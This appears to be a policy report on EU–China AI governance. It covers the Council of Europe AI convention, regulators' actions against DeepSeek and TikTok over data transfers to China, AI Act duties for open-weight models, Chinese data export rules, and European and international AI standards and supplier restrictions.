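The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has 46 member countries. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires governments to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention matches Abram's description of Europe better than the AI Act does. Governments must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, but can choose how to deal with risks from other companies.

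The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel, Norway, Iceland, Georgia, Moldova, Andorra and San Marino signed that day. Canada, Japan and Switzerland were among those that signed in 2025. China did not take part in the negotiations, so it had no right to sign. It could join later only if every party agreed to invite it.

The convention would also be a weak basis for limiting surveillance by intelligence services. Like the AI Act, it lets governments exclude national security activities, though Verfassungsblog notes that the text refers to their other human rights obligations. China could object that the signatories demand limits on state power while exempting their own intelligence services. Europeans could reply that those services must still answer to the European Court of Human Rights.

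### What the difference blocks

Abram's conclusion holds for surveillance. If the EU and China agreed that the police may use live face recognition only when "necessary", a judge in Hamburg would decide what that word meant, while the police in Hangzhou would largely decide for themselves. The EU could not treat the two safeguards as equivalent.

It does not hold for rules that mainly bind companies. Regulators can decide how large a label should be, or whether a model stops when told to, without first settling who controls the police. The difference matters again when a technical rule gives the state information about people, such as records that link a hidden marker to a user, or when the state decides which answers are safe, as in China's political tests for chatbots.

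Chinese and EU law both already distinguish one-to-one from one-to-many face recognition, and this distinction could separate acceptable cooperation from surveillance. A one-to-one check compares a face with a single stored picture, as when someone unlocks a banking app. A one-to-many search compares it with a whole database to find out who someone is. The Chinese Measures define the two separately, and the AI Act excludes simple one-to-one checks from its rules on remote identification.

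The EU and China could work together on one-to-one checks. People's Daily reports that criminals combine leaked facial data with AI face swaps, and a fake that passes a Chinese payment app's check might also pass an EU bank's. Laboratories could exchange descriptions of such attacks and use volunteers' faces to test whether apps detect them.

They should leave out one-to-many searches and software that looks for suspicious behaviour. European researchers have not always been this careful. In 2021, according to MERICS, a researcher at the University of Huddersfield in Britain co-wrote a study on detecting "abnormalities" in people's behaviour on surveillance video. The other researchers came from a university in Xi'an that runs joint laboratories with China's Ministry of Public Security.

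## DeepSeek in Europe: personal data and duties under the AI Act

European regulators have acted against the chatbot DeepSeek and the video platform TikTok under EU rules on personal data leaving Europe. These rules also matter when a clinic receptionist pastes a patient's letter into a chatbot run from China. A laboratory in Hamburg must comply with them before it sends images of volunteers' faces to a partner in Hangzhou.

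### Italy: an order within two days

DeepSeek released its app worldwide on 15 January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations*. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, sent questions to the two companies behind the app. According to the Garante's *IA*, it asked what data they collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China.

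The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to. They had removed the app from Italian app stores, and they argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, did not apply to them.

The Garante disagreed in its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). The app was gone, but the website still worked and registered users could log in. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and the Garante had no doubt that DeepSeek did so.

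DeepSeek's argument had some basis. According to the GDPR's recitals, which explain its rules, the regulation doesn't apply just because a website is accessible from the EU. The company must also intend to serve people there. The Italian order gives little evidence of that intent. The Berlin authority later had more evidence, since the app stores described DeepSeek in German and people could use it in German.

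The Garante found that the companies had not answered its main questions. Their privacy policy was incomplete and available only in English, and it did not explain the legal basis for each use of data. They had no representative in the EU, and they stored the data in China without the security that the GDPR requires. The Garante ordered them to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy and opened a full investigation. Ignoring such an order can lead to criminal penalties as well as fines.

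It is unclear whether the order still applies. ECC-Net Italia, a consumer advice centre, reports that the service returned after DeepSeek made commitments on data protection, but no publicly known decision by the Garante confirms this.

DeepSeek was more cooperative in a second Italian case. In June 2025 the competition authority (AGCM), which also protects consumers, began to investigate whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its answers could be false. AGCM records that DeepSeek answered its questions and made a written submission in September. The case ended in January 2026 with binding commitments to give better warnings, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments* (2026). AGCM also investigated the French company Mistral and a Turkish chatbot provider, so it did not single out a Chinese company. This case may have been easier to settle because DeepSeek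 could add a warning without moving any servers.

### Berlin: a notice to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) told DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these. Matussek reports in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* that the authority decided against a fine because it could not have enforced one in China.

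Instead, on 27 June it notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act lets anyone send such a notice, and the platform must review it promptly but decides for itself what to do. A platform that knows about illegal content and leaves it online can become liable for it, but under Article 16 a notice establishes this knowledge only if a careful company could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Judging whether Chinese law protects a German user's chats well enough would take such an examination.

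Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* raises the concern that such notices could make Apple and Google judge complicated data protection disputes, and that an app might count as illegal in one member state but not in another. In September 2025, the news site Pulse Z reported in *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* that Google had refused the request. A report from one small outlet is weak evidence that Google did so, but it was free to refuse.

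The Italian and Berlin authorities also gave different legal grounds for objecting to storage in China. The Garante relied on the GDPR's security rules, and Berlin on Article 46, which covers transfers to other countries. The difference may come from the definition of a "transfer". Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities sit, a user who types data directly into a foreign company's website does not make a transfer. The foreign company does make one if it passes the data to another company that processes it outside the EU. Berlin based its case on DeepSeek's passing data to Chinese processors.

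### Why Chinese companies struggle to show equivalent protection

Personal data may leave the EU by two main routes. The European Commission can decide that a country protects data adequately, as it has for Japan and South Korea, but it has not done so for China. Without such a decision, the sender must provide safeguards, usually a standard contract in which the recipient promises to protect the data. The sender must also check that the data will get protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's.

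A contract with a Chinese company does not bind the Chinese state. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and its Data Security Law requires them to cooperate when the police or state security bodies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, also objects that DeepSeek's users lack enforceable rights and effective legal remedies in China comparable to those in the EU.

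China's foreign ministry says the government has never required companies to collect or store data illegally. But an official who demanded a user's chats under these laws would be acting legally in China, so the ministry's statement does not answer the objection.

The EU has also applied the equivalence test to the United States. In its 2020 *Schrems II* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending data there because American surveillance laws went too far. The Commission approved a new arrangement in 2023, after the US government had limited its intelligence services' access to data and set up a special court for complaints. China could reasonably point out that American agencies still collect a great deal of foreigners' data. Still, the Commission's approval shows that limits on access and an independent body to hear Europeans' complaints could help.

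Encryption cannot easily protect personal data that a chatbot processes in China. A company can store encrypted files there and keep the key in Europe, but a chatbot needs the readable text of a patient's letter to summarise it. In its recommendations on transfers, the European Data Protection Board could not envisage an effective technical safeguard where the recipient needs readable data and the authorities in its country have powers of access that go too far.

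### TikTok: a €530 million fine and an unfinished appeal

DeepSeek has no office outside China, so it has no lead authority in the EU and each national regulator has to act alone. TikTok, by contrast, is supervised for the whole EU by the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), because its EU headquarters are in Ireland.

The DPC began its inquiry in September 2021 (Judge Rory Mulcahy, *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission*, 2025). It concerned data that TikTok stored in Singapore and the United States but employees in China could open remotely. Under the GDPR, this access counts as a transfer to China even if nothing is stored there.

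On 2 May 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) announced fines against TikTok totalling €530 million. It fined the company €485 million for transferring users' data to China without showing that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's, and €45 million for not telling users until December 2022 that China was one of the destinations. The regulator gave TikTok six months to comply or suspend the transfers.

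TikTok's own assessment of Chinese law weakened its case by describing how the laws on terrorism, espionage, cybersecurity and intelligence differed from EU standards. TikTok maintained that these laws did not apply to data accessed remotely, but the DPC found that it had not verified this adequately. The decision rests on that failure, and the DPC did not find that Chinese officials had read anyone's data. TikTok says that Chinese officials have never asked for European users' data and that it has never given them any.

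TikTok had also repeatedly told the DPC that it did not store this data in China. In April 2025 it admitted that a limited amount had been stored on servers in China. It said it had discovered the problem in February and deleted the data. The DPC opened a second inquiry in July.

The appeal has gone partly TikTok's way:

- *November 2025:* The Irish High Court paused the suspension order. Irish Legal News' *High Court* quotes Mulcahy's view that the evidence of TikTok's losses was "robust", while harm to users' fundamental rights was "far from certain".
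- *April 2026:* The Supreme Court let the pause continue until the High Court had decided the appeal, RTÉ reported.
- *3 June 2026:* The High Court upheld both findings against TikTok but set aside the corrective orders and told the DPC to reconsider them.

Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains the reasoning of the June judgment. A regulator can find a violation by identifying a gap in the company's assessment, and does not have to investigate Chinese law itself. But the DPC had wrongly refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law, and had failed to explain why Project Clover, TikTok's programme of extra protection for European data, did not justify a milder order. Project Clover includes pseudonymisation, which replaces details such as names with codes.

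TikTok's data transfers can continue while the DPC reconsiders. Its chair, Des Hogan, said that any new sanctions would require a fresh procedure and that TikTok could appeal again, according to Halpin in *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*, reported on 30 June that the fine stood. She could not take into account the court's separate judgment on the fine, which it gave the same day but published only later.

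An office in the EU makes a company easier to reach, but Irish fines still take a long time to collect because a court must confirm them first. By September 2026, companies had paid barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion in fines that the DPC had imposed in total, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

### The app, the model and the developer

If the receptionist at the Hamburg clinic uses DeepSeek's app, the patient's letter goes to servers in China, but it stays in Hamburg if the clinic downloads an open-weight DeepSeek model and runs it on a computer there. DeepSeek's duties as a developer do not depend on where the clinic's data goes.

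| | Who controls it? | Does the letter go to China? | Main EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or website | DeepSeek | Yes | The GDPR, and the AI Act's transparency rules |
| The downloaded model on a European server | The clinic or its hosting company | No, unless they send it there | The GDPR for the clinic, and the AI Act for the particular use |
| Development and release of the model | DeepSeek | No, releasing a model does not involve the letter | The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |

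The Italian and Berlin cases concern the service that DeepSeek runs. Neither case led to a ban on the model, which is essentially a file of numbers and cannot send data by itself.

However, running DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, takes far more memory than an ordinary office computer has. Its 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A small clinic would therefore choose a smaller model or rent R1 from a European cloud company. If it rented R1, the clinic would have to make sure the service did not forward the letter to DeepSeek's servers.

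A DeepSeek model run on an organisation's own computers can still raise privacy problems, because it may have memorised personal data during training and may repeat it to users. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that organisations using someone else's model should check, in proportion to the risk, whether the developer broke the law in creating it. A clinic that ran the model this way would also get its weak safeguards and its refusals to answer some political questions.

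### When an open model is exempt

The AI Act exempts developers who release general-purpose models as open source from only some of its duties. The exemption does not apply if the model poses a systemic risk.

| Duty of the model's provider | Closed model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
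| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let people use, change and pass on the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models exclude research-only licences and models that people must pay to access. Optional paid services alongside a free model do not necessarily end the exemption.

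R1 has an MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Whether it escapes the additional duties for systemic risk depends partly on its training. DeepSeek built it on V3, a model that used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training V3 took about a third of the computation at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The further training that turned V3 into R1 also counts, but it would have had to take about twice as much computation as training V3 did for the total to reach the threshold. A later DeepSeek model could cross the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk.

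The Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository as one way of placing it on the EU market, so DeepSeek could not avoid these duties merely by saying that it does not do business in Europe. It has until 2 August 2027 to bring R1 into line with the rules for general-purpose models, but this grace period covers only models that were available before 2 August 2025.

The exemption also does not cover systems built on the model. A company that builds an open-source video generator on it must still mark the videos as AI-generated, and if the company sells an open-source system for scoring exams, the high-risk rules will apply.

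A representative under the AI Act is a person or company in the EU with a written mandate from the developer. It must check that the technical documents exist, keep them available for ten years and cooperate with the AI Office. If it believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the Office why. The GDPR representative that the Garante found missing has a separate role and answers questions about personal data. A Chinese company may need one, both or neither, depending on what it offers.

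A representative would give the AI Office someone to contact, but not necessarily any assets to collect a fine from. If the Office ordered a model off the market and the developer complied, the official download would disappear, but existing copies would keep working. The Office therefore has the most influence over a developer that wants to sell its next model in Europe.

### One well-known Chinese signatory

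Companies can sign the transparency code wherever they are based, according to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). In September 2026 the European Commission (2026) listed 95 signatories for the section on providers and 192 for the section on deployers. The only well-known Chinese company listed was the computer maker Lenovo, which had signed both sections. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were not listed.

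The separate code for general-purpose models had 26 early signatories in August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, but no Chinese developer.

A company that has not signed a code of practice may still comply with the law and do as much as the signatories. ByteDance already puts watermarks and Content Credentials in the output of some products, as the transparency code recommends. But a signature would give European regulators an agreed set of commitments to check, and the transparency code's signatories can join task forces that share practical experience. Chinese engineers would be useful there because they have worked with compulsory labels for longer.

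### China's rules for data leaving the country

China restricts exports of personal data too. Under its Personal Information Protection Law, companies must pass a security assessment by the CAC, file a standard contract with the CAC's provincial office, or obtain certification from an approved body. In March 2024 the CAC relaxed the requirements for smaller exports. For most companies, the option they must use now depends on how many people's data they have sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

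| People whose data the company exports | Ordinary personal data | Sensitive data, such as faces or health records |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 | No special procedure | Standard contract or certification |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | No special procedure | CAC security assessment |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Standard contract or certification | CAC security assessment |
| More than 1 million | CAC security assessment | CAC security assessment |

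Some data exports are exempt, such as the details sent when a traveller books a foreign hotel. Exporting "important data", which could endanger national security, the economy or public health if it leaked, always requires a CAC assessment, even if the data contains nothing about individuals. Companies may assume their data is not "important" unless the authorities have notified them or publicly announced that it is.

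In September 2025 Chinese authorities announced that the police had penalised Dior's Shanghai company under these rules for sending customers' data to its headquarters in France without using any of the three routes. The company had also failed to get customers' separate consent. The case raises much the same concern as DeepSeek's transfer of German users' chats to Hangzhou.

European and Chinese law differ in what a data exporter has to prove. A European company must examine whether the foreign state could access the data. Chinese law also protects individuals, but the CAC's assessment lets the state help decide whether an export threatens national security.

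Article 36 of China's Data Security Law could also obstruct the AI Office directly. It forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. If the AI Office demanded test records from a developer in Hangzhou, the developer might have to choose between a European fine and a Chinese one. Article 48 of the GDPR is a similar provision for personal data. Under it, a foreign authority's demand alone does not justify handing over the data, and courts in the EU can enforce the demand only if it rests on an international agreement.

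### What a joint test would have to send

Most tests that the EU and China could run together do not need real people's data, because testers can use made-up prompts and exchange only the scores.

Testing detectors is harder, because the laboratories also need genuine photographs and voices. Each side might recruit 500 volunteers. Chinese law treats faces as sensitive data, so the Chinese laboratory would need separate consent and a standard contract or certification to send its files. The Hamburg laboratory would need to show that its files would have equivalent protection in China, which TikTok could not do with far greater resources. It might instead warn the volunteers of the risks and rely on their explicit consent, but EU law treats this as an exception for particular situations, not for regular exchanges.

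The laboratories could avoid the problem by dividing the files into two sets. They would exchange drawings, landscapes and texts about invented people, and run their detectors on all of them. Photographs and recordings of volunteers would stay in the country where the laboratory made them, but both sides would use the same instructions for lighting, language, length and compression. If the laboratories got similar results on the shared files, their separate results for faces and voices would be easier to compare.

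Incident reports can also leave out personal data. Suppose a chatbot shows the Hamburg patient's letter to a stranger because its software has mixed up two conversations. Engineers elsewhere need to know the software version, the fault and the repair, but not the letter. The company could reproduce the fault with an invented patient and send them that example. If investigators needed the original records, the authorities where the records are stored could examine them and share their conclusions.

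Time is a greater obstacle for reports that a Chinese developer must send to the AI Office. A developer that needed Chinese approval for each report could easily miss the European Safety chapter's deadlines, the shortest of which is two days. The Chinese authorities could instead approve a standard form in advance, limited to the model's version, the type of failure, the harm and the immediate remedy. Developers could then use that form to report without seeking approval each time.

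The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information only with foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with it. The EU would need such an arrangement with China before passing on, for example, details of a European company's unpublished safeguards. It could send a notice containing no trade secrets or personal data before then.

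## Technical standards, suppliers and technological sovereignty

From December 2027, the AI Act will require a Chinese company selling AI recruitment software in the EU to manage risks, keep records and run a quality management system, a set of written procedures for developing, checking and correcting its product. Technical standards spell out what those procedures should contain, so the people who write the standards have considerable influence over what companies build.

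Europeans may still not buy software that meets a standard, because governments also consider who supplies a technology and whether another state could interfere with it or cut it off.

### How a standard gains legal force

In the EU, a standard for the AI Act goes through four stages, which the European Commission described in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

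1. *Request.* The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover particular articles of the Act. It made its first request in 2023 and replaced it in 2025.
2. *Drafting.* Experts write the text in a joint committee, JTC 21. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they have no vote.
3. *Enquiry.* National standards bodies and anyone else with an interest can comment on the draft.
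4. *Review.* The Commission checks the finished text against the Act. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The last step gives a "harmonised standard" its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. If the Hangzhou company follows the standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may use another method, but must then show that this method is good enough. The EU's Court of Justice treats these standards as part of EU law, and ruled in 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

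China's Standardization Law, whose current version has applied since January 2018, separates mandatory national standards (GB) from recommended ones (GB/T). It reserves GB standards mainly for matters such as health, safety, national security and the environment.

| Standard | Must a company follow it? | What does the company gain? |
|---|---|---|
| European standard cited in the Official Journal | No | Authorities presume that it meets the requirements covered |
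| Chinese GB | Yes. Nobody may make, sell or import products that fail it | Access to the market, if it also meets other rules |
| Chinese GB/T | No, unless a law or contract requires it or the company declares that it follows it | Evidence of good practice, and sometimes easier approval |
| International (ISO/IEC) | No, unless a law or contract requires it | A certificate that customers in many countries recognise |

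A recommendation can matter a great deal in practice, as the chatbot test GB/T 45654 shows.

### The committee where both sides meet

International AI standards come mainly from the committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which the two main global standards organisations set up in 2017. (China's national AI standards committee is also called SC 42.) Countries take part through their national standards bodies, which have one vote each, so China has one vote. The EU has no vote of its own, but member states such as Germany and France vote separately.

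A final draft normally passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. No single country can push a text through or veto it. The American standards institute ANSI runs the committee's secretariat. According to John Seaman of the French think tank Ifri, no Chinese participant held a secretariat post in the committee's five working groups in 2024. He nevertheless considered China's participation active and constructive.

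As members of the World Trade Organization, the EU and China have both promised to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.

### One text in Geneva, Beijing and Brussels

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, shows how much a common text can cover. It describes a management system for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. Managers must set goals, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the AI's effects on people, audit their own work and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, such as checking data quality. A company can leave out a control if it explains why.

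China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a recommended standard, GB/T 45081-2024, and Europe adopted it as CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). The EU and China therefore already share a standard for managing AI, but not one for labels or safety tests.

The European Commission refused to accept the ISO management system standard as proof that a company meets Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. It found "foundational differences" in how the two texts understand risk and in what their management systems are for. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, normally on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. The Act's purpose is to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

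Suppose the recruitment software wrongly rejects 200 older applicants a year. One sues, which costs the company €10,000, but fixing the fault would cost €300,000. A company that considered only its own objectives might leave the fault alone. Under the AI Act, all 200 applicants have suffered harm, whether or not they sue.

ISO/IEC 42001 does call for companies to assess effects on individuals and society, and a conscientious company that used it might well find and repair the fault. But the company largely decides for itself which risks are acceptable, which is a serious weakness when the law concerns fundamental rights.

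CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout an AI system's life. Companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 do not have to start again, because *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, points them to a mapping between their existing system and the Act's obligations.

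The Hangzhou company could keep much of what it built for the Chinese standard, such as its internal audits, staff responsibilities and records. It would have to add Article 17's specific requirements, including a strategy for complying with the Act, monitoring after the sale and procedures for reporting serious incidents to European authorities. An American company with an ISO certificate would have to do the same, so the Commission's decision does not discriminate against China.

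### The European standards in late 2026

The quality management standard is the furthest along. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

Two other important standards reached the enquiry stage in May. One is on risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)). The other, on protecting AI systems against attack, is due to be published on 12 January 2027 (catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*). The Commission would still have to review it after that.

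In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on delayed standards if the enquiry went well, aiming to finish by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), any comments received during the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. This saves months, but companies may have to follow a text with known faults, and a Chinese committee that wanted to align its own standard would be copying a text that might soon change.

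If a standard is inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered an unsuitable standard.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the writing of the standards and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. The European Commission replied that it did not have this information either. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations. The Commission pointed to a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

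On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). This matters for sovereignty as well as democracy, because Europeans cannot judge how much influence Chinese or American companies have over their standards if they don't know who employs the experts involved.

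### A 2024 warning, two years later

Seaman had already raised the question of foreign influence in October 2024, in the Ifri brief *AI and Technical Standardization in China and the EU*. He argues that the two sides have different priorities. The EU uses standards to enforce the AI Act, while China wants to lead in AI standardisation and to balance control against innovation. Seaman feared that separate standards could produce technical systems that no longer work together, because companies find it expensive to switch once they have built on one standard. He made three recommendations that can be checked against later events.

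Seaman wanted international AI standards to go through established organisations, namely ISO and IEC. The EU and China share the text of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for good management, which supports this advice. But the advice has a limit, because the EU still needs a different standard, EN 18286, for its law. This split is less severe than Seaman feared, since one company can follow both standards.

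The EU and China could clarify who may take part in setting standards. When the Commission ordered standards for the AI Act, it reduced ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, to an observer. It cited ETSI's exposure to non-European companies such as Huawei and Microsoft. China's Foreign Investment Law promises foreign-owned companies equal participation in standard-setting, but Seaman reports that European companies meet many obstacles in practice, especially in strategic fields. He proposed clear rules and reciprocity. The Ombudsman's request suggests that Europe's own rules also still leave much unclear.

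Seaman warned that China was strong in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which Europe and the United States had neglected in AI standardisation. Two years later, in November 2026, the chair of the ITU's study group on security said that China had become its largest partner and that Europeans wanted to become more involved. The remarks support Seaman's warning, though *European Experts Look to China for Stronger Cooperation on AI Governance* (Wang Kai, 2026), which reported them, appeared on a Chinese state news site that has an interest in presenting China as indispensable. The study group is working with Alibaba and other companies on a standard for digital identities that would work across platforms.

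Seaman expected the EU to shape AI elsewhere through standards for its own market, an influence known as the "Brussels effect". He may have overestimated how quickly this could happen, since the first of these standards gained legal effect more than two years after the AI Act entered into force. By 2026 China was leading work on 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua, though that count does not measure their importance.

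### When a safe product comes from a distrusted supplier

Testing a product against a technical standard can show that it works properly at the time, but not what its supplier will do later. The maker of a mobile phone antenna can change the antenna's software remotely, and a government with enough power over the maker could demand a harmful change. This is the main European argument for restricting some suppliers even when their products pass every technical test.

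The EU began with 5G networks, where its "toolbox" of January 2020 recommended that member states limit high-risk suppliers but left the decision to them. By June 2023, when the Commission declared that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers, only ten member states had restricted or excluded high-risk suppliers. According to AICGS's *A Transatlantic Approach to Global Technology Standards Competition with China?*, Germany's IT Security Law 2.0 restricts "untrustworthy" suppliers and refers to the security policy goals of Germany, the EU and NATO. In 2024, German network operators agreed with the government to remove Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026.

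On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed to make such restrictions binding across the EU through a revised Cybersecurity Act. The proposal would allow the EU to identify countries that raise cybersecurity concerns, list high-risk suppliers and restrict their components in 18 critical sectors, including energy, transport and health. Mobile network operators would have 36 months after the list is published to remove key components. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the proposal before it becomes law.

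It is aimed at information technology in general, so it could also affect AI. The Hangzhou company's recruitment software is an unlikely target, but a Chinese AI system that controls a power grid is an obvious one. Such a system could be excluded even if it met every harmonised standard for the AI Act.

China's foreign ministry has called such restrictions protectionist and says they are not based on evidence of wrongdoing. The objection has some force, because a supplier cannot disprove a future danger. A supplier can publish its source code or let the customer control updates, but it cannot change the laws of its home country. Supporters of the restrictions can reply that a state should not wait for sabotage before protecting a hospital or a power station. Both arguments also apply to American suppliers, since American law gives the US government powers over them too.

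The EU has started to measure this kind of dependence. In October 2025 the Commission opened a €180 million tender for cloud computing and published a framework for scoring the bidders' sovereignty. The criteria include which countries' laws apply to the provider, where its hardware and software come from, and whether the service could continue without support from outside the EU. These criteria affect American cloud companies at least as much as Chinese ones, because American companies dominate the European market.

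### Research: who pays, and who may join

The EU also restricts Chinese participation in Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027. The programme's founding regulation, 2021/695, allows the EU to limit participation in order to protect its strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. Since the work programme for 2023 and 2024, organisations established in China have generally been unable to join "innovation actions", which turn research into prototypes and products. They can take part in many other projects, but they normally have to fund their own work.

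Under these general rules, a Chinese university might help study why watermarks fail, but it could not normally join an innovation action that builds a commercial detector. Individual calls for proposals can have stricter rules.

MERICS shows why Europeans are cautious. In a collection of almost 37,000 AI papers that European and Chinese researchers co-wrote between 2017 and 2022, 16,386 had a co-author from a Chinese institution controlled by the military or closely tied to it. For one paper, a researcher at the German military's university in Munich worked with a Chinese military university on analysing satellite and aerial images, which also helps weapons find targets.

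Many papers written with such institutions dealt with medicine or the environment, however, and MERICS advises against cutting research ties broadly. Europe also benefits from these ties, since joint papers were cited more often than European papers in general, and many were about computer vision, where China is a leader. EU funding rules would affect only part of this work. Of the papers that named a funder, 80% had Chinese funding, and most collaborations began with individual scientists rather than institutional agreements.

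### China's own drive for independence

China's government also wants to depend less on foreign technology. Ruhlig (2023) links this aim to concern about Western influence and to "dual circulation", Xi Jinping's policy of strengthening the domestic economy while continuing to trade with the world. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 made technological self-reliance a priority, as ISDP notes. American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips, which became much stricter in October 2022, gave China a further reason, because Beijing sees a high risk in relying on suppliers that a foreign government can cut off.

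China has several legal tools for this purpose:

- *Security reviews:* Operators of critical infrastructure must submit purchases that could affect national security to a review. In May 2023 the CAC announced that products from the American chipmaker Micron had failed one, and told these operators to stop buying them.
- *Technology exports:* In August 2020 China added personalised recommendation technology and several speech technologies to its list of restricted exports. A Chinese company that wants to transfer them abroad needs permission.
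- *Raw materials:* In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earth elements and related magnets. Some European car suppliers had to stop production lines because the licences came too slowly.

The rules on data leaving the country, which apply to a joint test of faces and voices, add another layer of control.

The dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, shows how a measure that one side takes to protect itself can threaten the other. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving itself the power to block the company's decisions, because it feared that important technology would leave Europe. Within days, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The case is more worrying for Europe because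 it depended on simple, cheap chips, while its security policy usually concentrates on advanced technologies.

### Do common standards free customers or trap them?

A common standard can reduce dependence on suppliers by making them easier to replace. If a German hospital uses a Chinese AI system that reads X-rays and stores the results in a common format, the hospital can later move those results to a European product. A small company can also compete more easily if it knows exactly which format its product must support and which tests it must pass.

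But the same standard helps a strong supplier sell in more places. A large company can send experts to meetings for years to argue for the method it already uses. It may own patents that the standard requires, so its competitors have to pay it. Once many customers have adopted the standard, a better alternative may come too late. Abram adds that, conversely, the more widely people use Chinese AI systems, the easier it becomes for China to shape technical standards and eventually governance, although he thinks most Chinese companies expand abroad mainly to make money.

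European think tanks draw different conclusions. FIIA's *China's approach to AI standardisation* (2024) describes AI standards as a major area of international competition. China Kennisnetwerk (2025), a Dutch network of China experts, argues that Beijing has aligned its leading companies, state institutions and diplomacy to spread Chinese standards, and that Europe should make standards part of its industrial policy. ECFR's *The tech standards that shape the future* also calls for closer scrutiny of China, but warns against politicising a system that still works mostly to the advantage of Western economies.

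ECFR's warning matters for cooperation on AI. If Europe opposed every Chinese proposal because of its origin, China would have more reason to develop standards elsewhere, and European companies would lose the chance to influence them. Europe can judge the proposals by their effects instead. A standard for testing whether a watermark survives compression favours nobody in particular, unless it requires one company's watermark. A standard that prescribes the design of an entire AI platform could tie a city to its supplier for decades. European negotiators should support the first kind of standard much more readily, and ask companies to disclose relevant patents before the vote.

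### Europe's dependence on the United States

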